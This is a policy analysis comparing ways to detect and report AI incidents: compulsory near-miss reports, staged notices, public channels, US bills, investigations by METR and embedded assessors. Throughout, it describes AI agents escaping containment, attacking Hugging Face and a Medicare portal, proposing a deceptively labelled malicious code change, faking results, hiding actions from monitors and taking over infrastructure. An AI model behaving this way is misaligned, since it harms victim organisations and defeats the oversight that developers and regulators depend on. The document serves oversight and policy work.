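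If a law had required developers to report any containment failure (an agent getting past the limits isolating it) within 72 hours, OpenAI's report would have been due around 29 May, 43 days before the break-in began. Even if an official had misjudged the report, as OpenAI's staff misjudged the June alarm, someone would have had to write down that agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other notes, and the staff on call in June might have seen that account.

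A trigger of this kind works best when logs can show whether it applies. For example, they can show whether an agent connected to the internet from an isolated machine, used a login that nobody gave it, entered another organisation's system or switched off a monitor. Under SB 53, the test for deception is instead whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can debate for weeks. Clear triggers would also cover the Medicare agent, which was allowed online but not into the portal's private files.

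Broad reporting triggers could bring in more reports than an authority can review. The US road safety agency had about 44 seconds for each complaint about cars, and a small AI regulator might have no more time for each report. If ten developers each recorded 500 near misses a year, and an official needed four hours to check each report, the 5,000 reports would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time staff. That is nearly a third of the AI Office's whole safety team, which has 38 people.

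Developers could instead send a log of near misses every quarter and write full reports only on the worst 2%. If each log took 20 hours to review, the 40 logs and 100 full reports would need 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. The developers would choose which cases counted as the worst, so the authority would also need to check a random sample of log entries.

A common format would make the logs easier to compare. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase for standard fields covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The format should also leave room for a plain description, because evidence of a single fault can end up split across categories, as General Motors' reports show.

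### A short notice first

Singapore and Australia want AI companies to report incidents sooner. On 13 October, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately so that governments could follow events in real time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Australia's prime minister had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the Medicare breach. OpenAI is now working with the Australian government on formal reporting protocols.

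Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said on 15 October that the company now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He didn't commit to a number of days and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline.

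If OpenAI promised to report as soon as it was confident, it would still decide when to report. Such a promise might not have shortened the 29 days or more that it spent checking the Medicare case.

Lehane also said that some governments want a deep analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He favours common international standards but would let each government choose its deadline.

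Staged reporting can satisfy both kinds of government. Within perhaps 72 hours, the developer would briefly report which system was affected, when, whether the activity was continuing, and any passwords to replace. A full analysis would follow weeks later. The EU's Code of Practice already allows an incomplete first report. According to The Decoder, METR proposes something similar for outside investigations, with a narrow first inquiry to establish the basic facts and then a full one that could take months.

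Early reports will sometimes be wrong. One of the METR researchers who spent six days at OpenAI told The New York Times, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the Hugging Face attack changed "in big ways" during that time. A notice based on a mistaken first impression could identify the wrong company as responsible or lead a victim to search for a nonexistent intruder.

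The notice should therefore include only facts that help people limit the damage, and indicate how certain each one is. Services Australia could fix the portal without knowing why the agent had broken in. Developers would also need to be able to correct honest mistakes without penalty, or their lawyers will hold back the notice until the investigation is over. Some false alarms would remain, but a victim is usually better off spending a day on unnecessary checks than going four weeks without being told.

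Another danger of detailed reports is that a description of how an agent escaped could help an attacker use the same flaw. A central archive of such descriptions would also be worth stealing. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

Software companies have long dealt with this by reporting a flaw privately and publishing details after a repair, and Lehane has suggested AI incidents need similar norms. The authority and the victim would get the technical details before the public. Without a default publication date, however, the details might never be published. OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named in cases from the search of its old records, and publishes a general account if it declines. This is considerate to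 victims, but outsiders can't easily check a general account.

### Reports from more people

People other than developers also see incidents. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Developers would have to report serious incidents, anyone in the industry could volunteer information about lesser ones, and members of the public could describe what had happened to them. Wei and Heim describe the plan as "federated", with government, industry and nonprofits using one reporting standard.

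In the DseWiki case, a public reporting channel might have helped someone spot the pattern before late August if the site's moderator and a few owners of the other sites that agents used had sent examples to it. But the moderator took the pages for spam, which most people don't report to a government.

Wei and Heim offer better evidence from aviation. Researchers estimated that about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US authorities' reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Extra channels therefore helped even where the main one worked well. But a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a rogue AI agent, so a reporting system for AI incidents would probably capture a smaller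 share.

The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and flight attendants. An AI equivalent might have separate forms for developers' employees, contractors that build tests, cloud providers and website owners, each covering the evidence that group sees.

Independent databases are not enough on their own. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack industry support and the details needed to learn from incidents. Eight of the nine industries they studied had also set up other kinds of reporting. Public reports would be noisy, so an authority would need people who could connect related reports, such as a teacher's complaint about her wiki and a developer's report of an escaped agent.

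### Bills before the US Congress

Congress is considering several proposals but has not enacted a general duty to report. In September, CNA described a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it caused harm. Senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence that they had taken reasonable precautions.

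Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. He said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. None of these proposals had created a reporting duty when Fischer and Presta described the rules on 30 November.

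A kill switch would mainly improve the last step of detection, when someone acts on what they know. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and it already had the power to stop its own tests. A kill switch law would have helped only if it had also led the company to monitor its agents more closely.

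Individual lawmakers have asked for the missing information in letters, which can embarrass a company but can't force it to answer. One senator gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment, according to Capitol Releases. The letter also asked whether the company had restricted METR's access to information.

### One-off investigations

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

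The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from its final week. The agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure was outside the scope. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the takeover was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

The public account would have been much less complete if OpenAI had stuck to the original two days and not allowed extra visits. During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said they learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves.

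METR used AI agents to read much of the material. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR's chief scientist called them "very credulous". In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR could describe the terms and comment on the redactions, and it said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR's statement is useful assurance about the material it saw, but not about material outside the scope.

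METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was broader, covering agents used inside four developers. It documented 44 incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes, took extra permissions, faked results or tried to cover their tracks, among other things. These incidents came to light because the companies gave METR access voluntarily; no law required them to report the cases. The report appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI still had no misbehaviour monitors on the evaluations where that attack began. Even good evidence of a general danger may not lead a company to monitor the right places.

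For future investigations, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would help it determine whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the proposed fixes were likely to work. METR couldn't fully answer these questions in its six days at OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) argued for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. It cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Such a regulator could set the scope of its investigations and ask why staff had let the June run continue. It would need expert investigators and would have to protect trade secrets, but Khlaaf notes that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems despite similar concerns.

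### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer. An assessor might notice something before anyone knows an incident has happened, unlike an investigator who arrives after an attack. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators could watch models during training, follow the decisions about them, check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents.

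A three-week trial at OpenAI showed the value of such access. From 21 July, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood studied the company's monitoring code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't checked the repairs.

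Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

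Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

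OpenAI announced four groups of assessors on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the published terms are considerably narrower:

| Arrangement | Length or start | What the outsiders examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Models and safety practices; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
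| METR at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two reports, with redactions; OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
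| Goodfire at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

OpenAI's rules on Apollo's conversations with employees could matter as much as its rules on documents. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

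The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. But if an engineer tells an assessor that a manager ignored an alarm, and the documents that would prove it are outside the agreed scope, the assessor can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The assessors also can't read Slack, where staff discuss their work, as Von Arx pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

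The most harmful failure in June was that staff misjudged a warning, and none of the four assignments covers that failure. Mowshowitz observes that none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor studying one training run might find a dangerous model and still never learn that the on-call team had let a different run continue.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Visiting experts may later work for a competitor, and a leaked training method could be worth a lot of money. Employer-issued devices that never leave the building and cooling-off periods before assessors take certain other jobs reduce this risk. Cases are harder when a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For instance, METR cannot see Anthropic's model architecture, and Reuters' sources said that such information was a sticking point in negotiations.

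Independence is another weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own assessors, and Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business will evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors can investigate. Even an unpaid assessor may soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back.

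Legislators could address some of this by setting minimum terms. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it doesn't define "appropriate". They add that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous. A law could guarantee evaluators private interviews with any employee, let them disclose every redaction, and have a public body choose them and pay them from a fund that developers finance. It could also require them to examine how staff responded to a sample of real alarms.

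### The designs compared

| Design | Step it would mainly improve | What it could reveal | What it would still miss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of near misses and containment failures | Reporting | Known escapes in testing and training, such as those of May | Anything the developer hasn't noticed | Weak for AI: mostly reconstructions of the 2026 cases |
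| A short notice, then a full analysis | Reporting and action | Known break-ins, days instead of weeks after discovery | The time before discovery, which was often longer | Moderate: the Medicare dates show the possible gain, but nobody has tested the design on AI |
| Protected voluntary reports | Reporting | Mistakes that companies or staff would otherwise hide | Incidents that seem too damaging to admit | Moderate in aviation; untested for AI |
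| Public and industry channels using one standard | Flagging and understanding | Patterns across websites, customers and developers | Events that leave no sign outside the developer | Good for bird strikes; anecdotal for AI |
| One-off investigation by invitation | Understanding | How a known attack happened | Whatever the developer leaves out of the scope | Moderate: METR's findings were detailed but covered mainly one week |
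| Investigator with power to compel evidence | Understanding and action | Staff decisions and records that a company would prefer to withhold | Incidents nobody knows to investigate, and lost records | Weak: the case rests on comparisons with other industries |
| Embedded assessors | Flagging and understanding | Weak monitors and incidents the developer has overlooked | Matters outside their scope, and discussions they can't see | Moderate for finding weak monitors; too early to judge for incidents |
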